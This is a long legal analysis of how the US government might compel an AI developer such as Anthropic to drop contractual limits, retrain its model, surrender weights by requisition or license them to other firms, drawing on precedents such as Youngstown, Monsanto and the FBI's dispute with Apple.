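On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the court to do so (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that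 it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in effect for now.

### The same model without the contract limits

If the Pentagon had issued an order under the Defense Production Act, its lawfulness would have depended on what the order required of Anthropic. Rozenshtein says the government could demand Claude as it is, without the contractual bans, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove limits from the model itself. He thinks the Pentagon most likely wanted the first.

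The government's argument for this demand is that it would be asking for an existing product on different terms, since Claude under an "all lawful uses" clause has the same weights and abilities as Claude under Anthropic's usage policy. The act allows the president to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. Terms of use are conditions, the argument goes, so he can replace Anthropic's terms with his own.

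Anthropic would deny that the product is the same. Customers buy access to a model subject to certain terms, and Anthropic has never supplied Claude to the Pentagon without the two bans. On this view, unrestricted Claude is a product the company does not sell. Anthropic could therefore rely on the exception for "an item not supplied", and on its right to refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. It could add that "conditions", in a clause about allocating goods and services, most naturally refers to how they are distributed, and is unlikely to let the president rewrite a supplier's contract.

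The facts of the dispute support both sides. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance never varied, which supports Anthropic's claim that they are part of what it sells. But Anthropic had already loosened other terms for national security customers and offered to drop more, so its usage policy looks negotiable. The bans were also purely contractual and had no effect on how the software runs, which makes them hard to describe as a feature of it.

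Anthropic also could not count on the exceptions in the regulations, because Commerce can override them. A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that the act speeds up delivery of commercially available products, whereas Claude Gov is custom-built for the government. This argument seems weak, because Congress wrote the act to organise military production, which includes products such as tanks that are rarely available commercially.

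Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government, and that seems right for this demand. An order to drop the bans would also require very little of Anthropic. For copies already on military systems, the company would not need to write code or deliver files, and the order would only change what the Pentagon was permitted to do with them.

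### Retraining the model

Some of Claude's limits are trained into the model, which makes them much harder to remove than a contract clause. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles about matters such as privacy, political freedom and avoiding harm. To get these limits removed, the government would need Anthropic to do new technical work.

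The government's best textual argument is that Claude is a critical technology item, so retraining it falls within the act's definition of "services". The government could also point out that Anthropic already adapts models for national security customers, as it did with Claude Gov, so an order for another adapted version would require more of a service the company supplies.

Anthropic would reply that it has never supplied this service. It adapted Claude Gov in ways it considered safe, and selling those changes does not necessarily oblige it to make changes it considers unsafe. Lee and colleagues argue that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a fundamentally different system whose behaviour in high-stakes settings is hard to predict. That probably overstates the effect of a small change, such as making a model refuse fewer questions about weapons. But even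 a small change produces new weights, so calling the result a new product is far more natural than when only the contract changes.

If it is a new product, the government faces the unsettled question of whether the act covers products a firm does not make. Baker disagrees with the officials who think it does, arguing that if Congress had meant to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation on items not supplied supports Baker's view, since it would make little sense for Commerce to let firms refuse such orders by default if the statute plainly required them to make whatever the government asked for.

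The major questions doctrine, which makes courts wary of reading large powers into vague statutes, would strengthen that reply. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic would argue that the power to decide what values a developer trains into a widely used AI model is at least as important as the power to impose those tariffs, and that a 1950 statute about industrial production does not clearly grant it.

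The government would answer that Congress was unusually explicit in letting presidents direct private industry under this statute, so a judge cannot treat compulsion as a surprising power that officials found in an obscure clause. That argument is good in a dispute about one customer's contract terms but less convincing for retraining, because authority to decide who gets steel first does not obviously include authority to redesign what a company makes. However, the major questions doctrine gives courts some discretion over what counts as "major", and they might well be reluctant to use that discretion during a war.

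### The Apple comparison

The nearest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to compel Apple to help it get into locked iPhones. In the best-known case, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help in February 2016, and Apple contested the order. The government dropped the case the following month after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it.

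In a separate case in New York, a magistrate judge refused the government's request, concluding that it was asking the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The two cases are useful to Anthropic only as an analogy, because the judges ruled in opposite ways and neither decision binds other courts.

The analogy is close in that the government wanted each company to use its own engineers to undo a protection it had deliberately built. That is more intrusive than buying a company's product or demanding records it already holds. Apple and Anthropic could both say that the government was asking them to make something contrary to the product they sell.

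Against Apple, the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their existing powers. The Act fills gaps in procedure and does not mention making companies produce things. A judge could therefore refuse the FBI's request because Congress had not given it that power directly. The Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion, so Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal case against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

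The procedure would also favour the government. The FBI had to persuade a judge before Apple had any duty to act, whereas under the production act officials issue the order themselves and the company has to persuade a judge to block it. The New York judge's reasoning could still apply under the production act, however. A court could accept that Congress authorised compulsion in general but find that it never chose to let the government make a company disable its own safeguards.

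### Training as speech

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people express views they reject. Developers decide how a model should answer and what it should refuse, much as an editor decides what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some uses of algorithms to select and arrange content are protected expression. If training is expressive in the same way, an order to remove Claude's objections to autonomous killing would compel Anthropic to express values it opposes. The company's "constitution" helps this argument because it sets out in writing the values that Anthropic tries to build into the model.

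The argument is open to challenge because some of the justices in *Moody* doubted how far its principle extends, and because a model that composes its own answers is less like an editor than a social media feed is. A government lawyer could also distinguish the weights from the code and the answers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People read a model's answers too, but nobody writes the weights by hand or reads them for their meaning. A training process produces these numbers and a machine uses them, so a court might decide they are closer to a machine part than to speech.

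This reply is strongest when the government wants a copy of the weights. Handing over a file would not make Anthropic say anything, even if the answers the model later produced were speech. The reply is weaker against retraining, because the point of that order would be to change the answers. The government would then do better to point out that military staff using a model on a classified network know why it behaves as it does and are unlikely to mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. An order to change the public version of Claude would be much harder to defend.

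Anthropic's free-speech claim is weakest if the government forces it to drop the contractual bans, because the company could still say that Claude should not control lethal weapons. The Pentagon would no longer be bound by a promise not to use Claude that way.

The 2026 rulings do not settle whether the government can force a company to change its model. Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy, but disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for it. Anthropic had no retraining order to challenge, so neither court had to decide whether training a model is a form of speech.

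### What the threat achieved

The Pentagon might not have needed to win in court. Baker observed that the government can sometimes get a result from potential authority without using it, and Rozenshtein applies this to Hegseth, who needed only a threat credible enough to change behaviour. Legal uncertainty helps the side making the threat, because a company's lawyers cannot promise that it would win, and its executives could be prosecuted if it wilfully disobeyed.

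The events of 2026 offer only limited support for this. When threatened with the Defense Production Act, Anthropic refused within two days. Other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work, but they did so before Hegseth made the threat. Anthropic had also agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the earlier negotiations, but ordinary bargaining explains that concession at least as well.

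OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Lee and colleagues conclude that OpenAI got similar protections by building them into its technical systems and having its own staff work alongside officials. In an internal memo that was later published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". If Lee and colleagues are right, the Pentagon objected more to a supplier insisting on control over the limits than to the limits themselves.

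The exclusion was more damaging than the production act threat. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Future suppliers will have noticed. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes a threat of exclusion more credible than it was in February, while no comparable ruling supports a threat to order retraining.

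The government also weakened its position by making two threats that were hard to reconcile. Using the production act would have required it to treat Claude as important enough to national defence to justify compulsion, while excluding Anthropic required it to find that using Claude endangered national security. The San Francisco court treated the earlier threat of compulsion as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. It also pointed to an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Before the February meeting, a defence official had told Axios "we need them and we need them now", referring to Anthropic.

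These positions are not strictly contradictory, because an army can depend on a supplier and fear that dependence. Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives. If Anthropic's terms were the danger, the Pentagon could try to remove either the terms or Anthropic itself. This defence works reasonably well for an order that only changes a contract.

Forced retraining works badly when the government distrusts the company that would do it. The government told the courts that it could not trust Anthropic to train new versions of Claude without hiding something in them, and at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. An order to retrain Claude would rely on the same company, now acting under protest, to produce the next version. If officials believed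 their assessment, they would have more reason to demand a copy of the weights and have someone else retrain the model.

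## Requisition of property and the duty to pay for it

The government would need a model's weights before anyone other than the developer could retrain it. If the developer refused to sell a copy, officials might try to take one by requisition, in which the state acquires property, or the use of it, on its own authority and owes the owner payment.

A rated order compels a firm to sell at its usual price, but the firm can normally refuse to supply something it does not sell. Under requisition, the government can take property that the owner never offered for sale, and the Constitution sets the standard for payment. A developer that had always kept its weights in-house would therefore lose its best defence if the government requisitioned them. But the government needs legal authority to requisition property, and the Defense Production Act's general requisition power ended in 1953.

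### The power that Congress let lapse

The *Defense Production Act of 1950* put priority orders in Title I and requisition in Title II. Title II let the president take equipment, supplies and parts, and the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to find that the government needed the property for national defence, that the need was too urgent for it to wait or look for another source, and that it had exhausted all other means of getting the property on fair terms. An owner who thought the president's valuation too low received 75 per cent of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. When the need ended, the former owner would get a chance to buy the property back where practicable.

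The Pentagon would have struggled to make those findings against Anthropic in February 2026, when Hegseth was telling the company that the department had many other vendors.

Congress ended Title II on 30 June 1953 through the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953*. The same law extended Title I but restricted it by adding the scarcity finding.

A 1940 act, which has also ended, let the president requisition certain military and naval materials whose export the law had prohibited or curtailed (U.S. Code, 2000). Under a law like that, an export order such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could have been a step towards taking the model, if a court accepted that a model was a military material.

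### Seizing a plant

Narrower powers in other statutes still let the president order goods from a firm and take over its plant if the firm does not supply them.

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section (10 U.S.C. 4882) applies only in time of war or when war is imminent. It does not specify that Congress must have declared the war. Under these conditions, the president may order "necessary products or materials" of a type that a firm makes or could make. If the firm refuses to make them, give them priority or accept a reasonable price, the president may take immediate possession of a plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces.

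The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section (50 U.S.C. 3816), part of the Military Selective Service Act, allows the president to place orders even in peacetime if he determines that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security. He may order only articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to procure exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions other agencies now perform. For an order above $25 million, he must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may disapprove it. An order for a frontier model's weights at anything near their market value would far exceed that threshold.

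The selective service power covers a firm that "refuses or fails" to fill an order, so the president could seize the plant of a firm that tried to fill one and failed. Wilful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the production act. The U.S. Code also has a separate clause for factories that build ships or war material for the Navy, but it seems of little use for model weights.

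Congress wrote these clauses for factories, and they fit an AI developer badly. A data centre is plausibly a "facility", but neither section mentions services, so a model's answers probably fall outside both. The government could argue instead that the weights are the article and that a seized data centre can produce another copy, but that seems strained. Both sections require the government to pay rent for the plant, which suggests temporary possession rather than a right to keep a permanent copy of the most valuable thing inside. The selective service power also requires an article procured exclusively for military or atomic energy use, which might describe Claude Gov but hardly describes the commercial Claude.

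Developers often rent their machines from cloud companies, so a developer may have no plant to seize. The selective service power covers a facility "of such person", meaning the firm that received the order. The Title 10 section allows seizure only if the plant's owner or operator has refused an order. Officials might therefore have to send the cloud company its own order.

### A president acting without a statute

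American steelworkers were about to strike in April 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Title II was still in force, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He wrote that the president's command of the armed forces did not give him power to take private property to stop a labour dispute from halting production.

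Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories. A president's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does. When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. His authority is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.

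If a president cited no statute and ordered the Pentagon to copy a developer's weights, the developer would have a better legal argument than the government. Congress has set conditions for getting military goods from unwilling firms, and it let its general requisition power lapse. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category of presidential power for much the same reason, observing that "Congress has not left seizure of private property an open field". The government would argue that the order belongs in the zone of twilight because Congress has never legislated on copying weights, and copying does not close or occupy a business.

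The president could claim the strongest category instead if he first placed an order under the selective service power and the developer refused it. That claim would depend on whether the statute covers weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a similar need for clear authority if the government wants to license the release of AI models, because they think the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law.

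A war would help the president's legal case less than he might expect. Truman's lawyers argued that he had sent troops to Korea under his constitutional powers and could therefore secure the steel they needed. Jackson found it alarming that a president could gain control over the country's internal affairs by sending its forces abroad. Two other justices in the majority left more room for presidential action. Justice Harold Burton distinguished the strike from an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Justice Tom Clark thought a president could act in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it. A president who copied a model during a cyberattack that only the model could stop would have a much stronger case than one who copied it because contract talks had failed.

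### Whether copying is a taking

Even with a valid statute, the government would have to pay for any property it took, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that developers rely on trade secret law to protect their weights because copyright requires a human author, which a mathematical training process lacks, and patents cover only sufficiently specific inventions.

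Some people doubt that developers deserve this protection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's argument that AI companies built their models on creative work they had essentially stolen, and that the public should reclaim the wealth. But if a developer used books unlawfully, the claim would belong to the books' authors. It would not obviously give the Pentagon a right to take the weights without paying.

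A harder objection is that a developer still has its weights after the government copies them. The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemicals company, had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides and submitted the data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wanted to use the data when assessing later applicants' products and to disclose some of it publicly. The court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the right to exclude others is central to that property. Monsanto could still use its data to develop new products, but the court called this "irrelevant" to the economic impact on its property right, because the right's value lay in an advantage over competitors that disclosure or use by others would destroy.

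This answers the objection completely if the government publishes the weights or gives them to a rival. It is less decisive if the government keeps its copy in a military data centre, because competitors still would not know the secret. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, considered public disclosure of Monsanto's older data a taking, but wanted more evidence about what Monsanto had expected before deciding whether the agency's internal use was also one.

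Courts usually weigh three factors in such cases: the economic harm, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. They sometimes skip this balancing when the government appropriates property outright. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a claim of outright appropriation for a trade secret. xAI has made that claim against a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Hattingh finds the claim awkward, partly because publication would destroy a secret without transferring it to anyone. A developer forced to hand over its weights would not have that problem, because the government would hold the file and be able to use it.

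The *Monsanto* case depended largely on what the company could expect when it submitted its data. It had no claim for data submitted after a 1978 law warned it how the agency could use them, but it might have one for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when the law promised secrecy. A developer that voluntarily gives the government weights in exchange for some benefit should therefore obtain an explicit promise of confidentiality. The reasoning that defeated the later claim is much less useful to a government that takes weights by force, because the developer has not agreed to an exchange.

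The government might also argue that an emergency excuses it from paying. Musser notes that courts sometimes allow uncompensated takings in emergencies, but that exception seems easier to defend if officials destroy a dangerous model than if they keep it for their own use. A court would probably find that a compelled copy took something of value, even if the government kept the copy secret, and the larger dispute would be over how much value it took.

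Arguing that the order is a taking would not normally stop it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have blocked the agency, because the company could sue for compensation later. A developer that wants an injunction must therefore show that the government lacks authority, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. That argument could put compensation at risk, because the Court noted in *Youngstown* that its earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

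### What $4 billion of future earnings would be worth

The 1950 requisition title based compensation on the property's value when the government took it, and the Court in *Monsanto* referred to the loss in a secret's market value. Neither measure is the cost of making the property. Suppose a developer spent $2 billion training a model that would earn $4 billion, after running costs, before a better one replaced it. Civilian customers would provide $3.6 billion of those earnings and the military $0.4 billion. This example ignores interest and assumes that a buyer would pay the full value of the earnings.

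If the government takes a copy of the model on the day it is ready, for military use only, the developer keeps its civilian business but loses up to $0.4 billion because the military no longer needs to buy the service. The developer might claim more by arguing that a permanent copy without the usual restrictions would sell for a higher price. It could not easily claim the $2 billion it spent on training, since it still has the model and expects to recover that money from other customers.

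An exclusive seizure, in which the government takes the weights and forbids the developer to use them, costs the developer the whole $4 billion in expected earnings. The developer should not receive a further $2 billion for training, which would bring the award to $6 billion, because it would have recovered that expense from the earnings. If the same $2 billion had produced a model that could earn only $0.5 billion, the award would be about $0.5 billion. A later seizure would also reduce the award, because a model loses value as its successors approach. If the government waited until only $1 billion of earnings remained, it would owe about $1 billion.

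A leak is the most difficult case. Suppose the government takes a military copy and a thief publishes it halfway through the model's commercial life. The developer has already earned $1.8 billion from civilian customers and expected another $1.8 billion, but free copies reduce that to $0.6 billion. The leak therefore costs the developer $1.2 billion, and the $0.4 billion in lost military sales brings its total loss to $1.6 billion.

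A court that valued the loss on the day of the transfer would not know about the leak, but it could allow for the risk. If buyers at the time would have put the chance of such a leak at 10 per cent, the developer could claim 10 per cent of $1.2 billion, or $0.12 billion. Its award would be $0.52 billion, leaving it $1.08 billion short after the leak. It could bring another claim, but the government would answer that a thief had taken the secret and that theft is not a taking for public use. An explicit promise to protect the file would put the developer in a better position. It should not rely on the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes officials for unauthorised disclosure but, the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto*, does not guarantee confidentiality.

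A developer would also suffer indirect losses. Customers might leave because they distrusted a firm under government pressure, and investors might value its future models less highly. *Monsanto* did not decide whether the owner of a trade secret can recover such losses. Older cases about land and buildings generally do not allow it. *United States v. General Motors* (1945) describes lost future profits and goodwill as consequential losses that ordinary compensation excludes. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is a partial exception. The army had taken over a laundry during the Second World War, and the court allowed compensation for the value of the customer base because the government had temporarily taken over the business itself. A developer could use that case if the government seized its whole operation. The case would be much less helpful if the government took only a copy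 of the weights, so the developer would probably bear most of its indirect losses itself.

### Staff, know-how and the next model

Truman's order left the steel companies' managers in place, and the commerce secretary asked the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government. The government needed them to keep making steel. It would need an AI developer's researchers even more if it wanted new models, but requisition does not apply to people. Even the Defense Production Act's priority power has excluded employment contracts since 1950.

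jhallard argues that steel mills and AI laboratories both turn raw inputs into something valuable at great expense, but that laboratories have no settled recipe. Researchers make expensive training decisions under time pressure, and sometimes cannot explain why an experiment worked. In jhallard's imagined confrontation, a laboratory eventually delivers a compelled version of its model, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people then leave within a month, and reorganising their teams slows the rest of the company. Many senior researchers are rich enough to resign on principle, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

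The mechanism is plausible, although the timings are invented and some researchers might stay because they supported the war effort or thought the model would be less safe without them. jhallard points out that Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars and still had not regained a place among the top American laboratories. If high pay does not easily produce a successful team, compulsion seems unlikely to do better.

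A seized model could make up for some of the missing staff. jhallard describes a cycle in which better coding models help a laboratory build its next model faster. A government with the weights could try to use them the same way, but it would still need training data, many chips and people able to judge the results. It would also lack the feedback from commercial users that developers use to improve later models.

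Requisition therefore makes most sense when the government has an immediate use for a particular model. A military that needed to find flaws in its own software this month could benefit greatly from a copy, even if the copy was outdated a year later. But staying at the frontier would require the developer's continued cooperation, which taking the weights would put at risk.

### Minutes to copy, weeks to litigate

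Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a fast but ordinary speed for a data-centre connection. That assumes the developer cooperates or officials already have access. If officials seized the machines from an unwilling developer, they might need encryption keys and help finding the right files.

Even in a crisis, courts usually take much longer to act than it takes to copy model weights. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and a district judge ordered him to stop on 30 April, 22 days later. An appeals court suspended that order the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. In 2026, Anthropic waited 17 days between filing its San Francisco case and getting its first injunction. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the need is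 obvious, but even that might come after the copying had finished.

The delay mattered less for steel because the government could return the mills and pay for having used them. A judge could not be sure of recalling every copy of a model's weights, so the developer would do better to challenge the order before handing them over. But if it refused to comply while waiting for a ruling, and the order proved valid under one of the plant-seizure laws, its executives could face up to three years in prison.

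## Compulsory licences and forced sharing with other firms

A government may want other companies, as well as its own agencies, to run a model. With inventions, it can authorise other companies' use by granting a compulsory licence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which governs such licences in a crisis, defines one as an authorisation to use a protected invention without the right holder's consent. The owner is normally paid but can no longer sue to stop the licensee.

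Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and attackers are breaking into hospitals and power companies. The government wants three other firms, none of which has the weights, to run the model too, so that defenders can find and fix flaws faster.

### Permission without the file

Compulsory licences suit patents because an inventor has to publish the invention to get a patent. Under the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, the description must be clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, so a drug company with a compulsory licence can, at least in principle, read the patent and start work. The developer of a closed model has published nothing comparable, so a licence would protect the three firms from a lawsuit without giving them a model to run.

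Open weights are different because anyone can download them. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that they often come with contractual limits on commercial use and redistribution. If those limits were all that stopped the three firms from offering a security service, a licence that overrode them might be enough.

A frontier AI service also has several parts, and different rights protect them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) distinguish computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. Copyright protects code that people write, and a patent might cover an efficient way of running a model, but secrecy is the main protection for closed weights. So a government could license every patent and copyright involved without giving the three firms the weights.

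It would therefore need to order disclosure as well. American courts have ordered both in antitrust cases. In *United States v. National Lead Co.* (1947), a case about an international cartel in titanium compounds, the decree let other companies license the manufacturing know-how at a reasonable price. But a court can impose that remedy only after finding that a company broke competition law, and the developer in our example has done nothing wrong.

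### Government use of patents and copyrights

The main American instrument is section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*. If the government uses a patented invention or infringes a copyright, the owner can sue only for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The same applies when a contractor does so for the government with its authorisation or consent. The federal procurement rule *27.201-1 General* confirms that the owner cannot get an injunction or sue the contractor directly.

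Congress extended this protection to contractors in 1918. The Supreme Court later explained that Congress wanted contractors to supply the war effort "without fear of becoming liable themselves" (quoted in Braden and Kresh 2022). Morten and Duan (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?*, argue for using the section in pandemics and other national crises. Agencies have been reluctant to use it. KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, counts at least four efforts since 2001 to use the section for drug patents. The agencies opposed every one, partly because of the compensation they might owe.

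In the example, the government could hire the three firms to search federal networks for flaws and authorise them to use any patents and copyrights they needed. Under section 1498, the developer could claim payment but could not stop the firms from using its patented methods or copyrighted serving software. However, the section does not mention trade secrets or require an owner to hand anything over. If an employee leaked the weights to the firms, the section would not clearly protect them from a trade secret claim.

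The protection also covers only work done for the government. A federal contract to defend hospitals would probably qualify, but selling the same service directly to hospitals would not. Contractors can misjudge how far a government's rights protect them. Moderna, a supplier to the federal government, cited Northwestern University's licence to the government as a defence in a patent suit over its COVID vaccine. The defence failed, according to Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*.

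Other statutes add little. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials can declare compulsory licences under specialised laws such as the Atomic Energy Act, but these too apply to patents, and officials have reportedly seldom used them. A foreign aid law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Patents and technical information*, covers information as well and compensates owners for its "practice or disclosure". But it deals only with information the government already holds, so it would not help officials get weights from a developer.

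### March-in rights

The government has a stronger claim to inventions it helped fund. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the funding agency gets "march-in rights", which means it can require them to license the patent to another firm, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse.

*Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists four grounds for forcing the owner of a federally funded invention to license it. The government can act if the owner has not put the invention to practical use, has not met a health or safety need, has not met federal requirements for public use, or has broken a commitment to manufacture in the United States. Attacks on hospitals could plausibly create a safety need that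 the developer was not meeting.

The government would still struggle to use march-in rights in the example, because the weights are not a patented invention and private investors pay for most frontier training. At best, officials might find that the developer had used a training method that a university invented with a federal grant and then patented. They could license that method to the three firms, but the firms would still need months to train a model of their own.

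The procedure is also slow. Agencies have received about a dozen requests to march in, mostly over the price of drugs and other medical technologies, and have declined them all. In 2023 the health department refused a request over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, and cited the length of the proceedings among its reasons.

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard University that he was starting the process of licensing its patents to others, according to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. The American Institute of Physics reports that he accused Harvard of failing to disclose inventions on time, favour American industry and put inventions to practical use. In February 2026, GAO reported that still no agency had ever exercised this power, known as march-in rights, but several people it interviewed valued it as leverage. Hegseth similarly tried to use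 the Defense Production Act as leverage against Anthropic.

### What trade rules allow

A government outside the United States would also have to consider the WTO's TRIPS agreement. Article 31 allows a state to authorise use of a patent without the owner's consent. The state must normally try to negotiate with the owner first, but not in a national emergency. It must still pay the owner adequately, allow an independent review, supply mainly its domestic market, and be prepared to end the authorisation when the emergency is over.

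If the three firms were in India and the developer in California, the Indian government could use Article 31 to license the developer's Indian patents. That would not bring the weights to India. Article 31 does not cover trade secrets, which fall under Article 39. That article requires members to let owners prevent others from acquiring secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", such as by breach of contract or confidence.

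It is debatable whether Article 39 of TRIPS forbids a state to order disclosure. The state can argue that the article's examples concern dishonest competitors, and that TRIPS expressly bans compulsory licences for trademarks but not for trade secrets. A developer could answer that a right to keep information from rivals is worth little if a government can give them that information.

The state could also rely on Article 73, which permits any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A foreign state's attack on hospitals and power companies would fit this description much better than a purely domestic shortage of security engineers. However, WTO panels have held that they can check whether such an emergency exists.

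A successful defence under Article 73 would only excuse a breach of the trade agreement. A government would still need a domestic law that let it compel the developer, and the developer or its weights would have to be within its reach.

### The European Union's crisis licence

The European Union adopted its regulation on crisis licences in December 2025. Negotiators had argued most about trade secrets. In April, Preiss (2025) reported in *Dispute over trade secrets clouds EU crisis licensing talks* that the European Commission was trying to redraft the trade secrets article and had no support from member states. The compromise reached in May excluded any duty to disclose know-how, even in an emergency. Preiss (2025) described this exclusion in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill* as a win for companies such as Pfizer and Moderna.

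Under Article 2 of the final text, the regulation "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets". It covers patents, utility models (a lesser form of patent) and certificates that extend patent protection. The Commission could probably license a patented method that a program carries out, because the definition of a crisis-relevant product does not exclude software. But the regulation leaves software copyright law unchanged, so a licensee might still need the owner's permission to copy the program itself.

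The EU would have to declare one of the crises listed in the annex before three European firms could get even a patent licence. Two of the three crisis laws listed there concern public health, so a cyberattack would have to qualify as an emergency under the third, which covers the internal market. The Commission would then have to consult an advisory body, hear from the developer, and conclude that no voluntary agreement could provide access in time. Defence-related products are excluded, which might rule out a model adapted for military use.

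ECTA (2026), an association of European intellectual property practitioners, has raised a possible way for licensees to obtain know-how despite its exclusion. Article 13 requires owners and licensees to avoid anything that could undermine the licensing process, and a licensee might argue that withholding essential know-how undermines it. The argument looks weak because it relies on a general duty of good conduct to override a specific provision on trade secrets, and because the regulation's fines apply only to licensees.

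Lawmakers could remove the exclusion, but the rest of the regulation would then protect the developer poorly. The European Union relies on maximum quantities, special labels, a ban on exports and customs checks to stop licensees from misusing a product. Customs officers can hold a shipment of medicine at a port, but they would not see a weights file leave over the internet. A licensee that broke the rules would face a fine of at most €300,000, plus daily penalties if it continued, which is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. The licensee would also still have a copy of the weights after the crisis ended and the licence expired.

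### Aircraft, penicillin and vaccines

The United States has persuaded competitors to share technology in wartime, usually with some threat or inducement. When it entered the First World War in 1917, disputes over patents held by the Wright and Curtiss companies were obstructing aircraft production. Congress had given the army and navy $1 million to buy or condemn the basic patents, but that summer the manufacturers instead formed a pool that let members use one another's patents for a fixed fee per aircraft.

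The pool resolved the patent dispute but did not provide the know-how to build a modern warplane. To produce the British DH-4 bomber, American manufacturers needed a sample aircraft from Britain and had to prepare new drawings for their own production methods.

To make penicillin in the Second World War, by contrast, companies mainly needed to learn how to grow the mould in bulk, and patents were a minor obstacle. A federal laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, developed better methods and shared them, while officials arranged for firms to exchange results and helped them get scarce equipment. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 1,600 billion in 1944. The government had its own expertise to contribute and the firms took part willingly, so this is weak evidence of what it could achieve by force.

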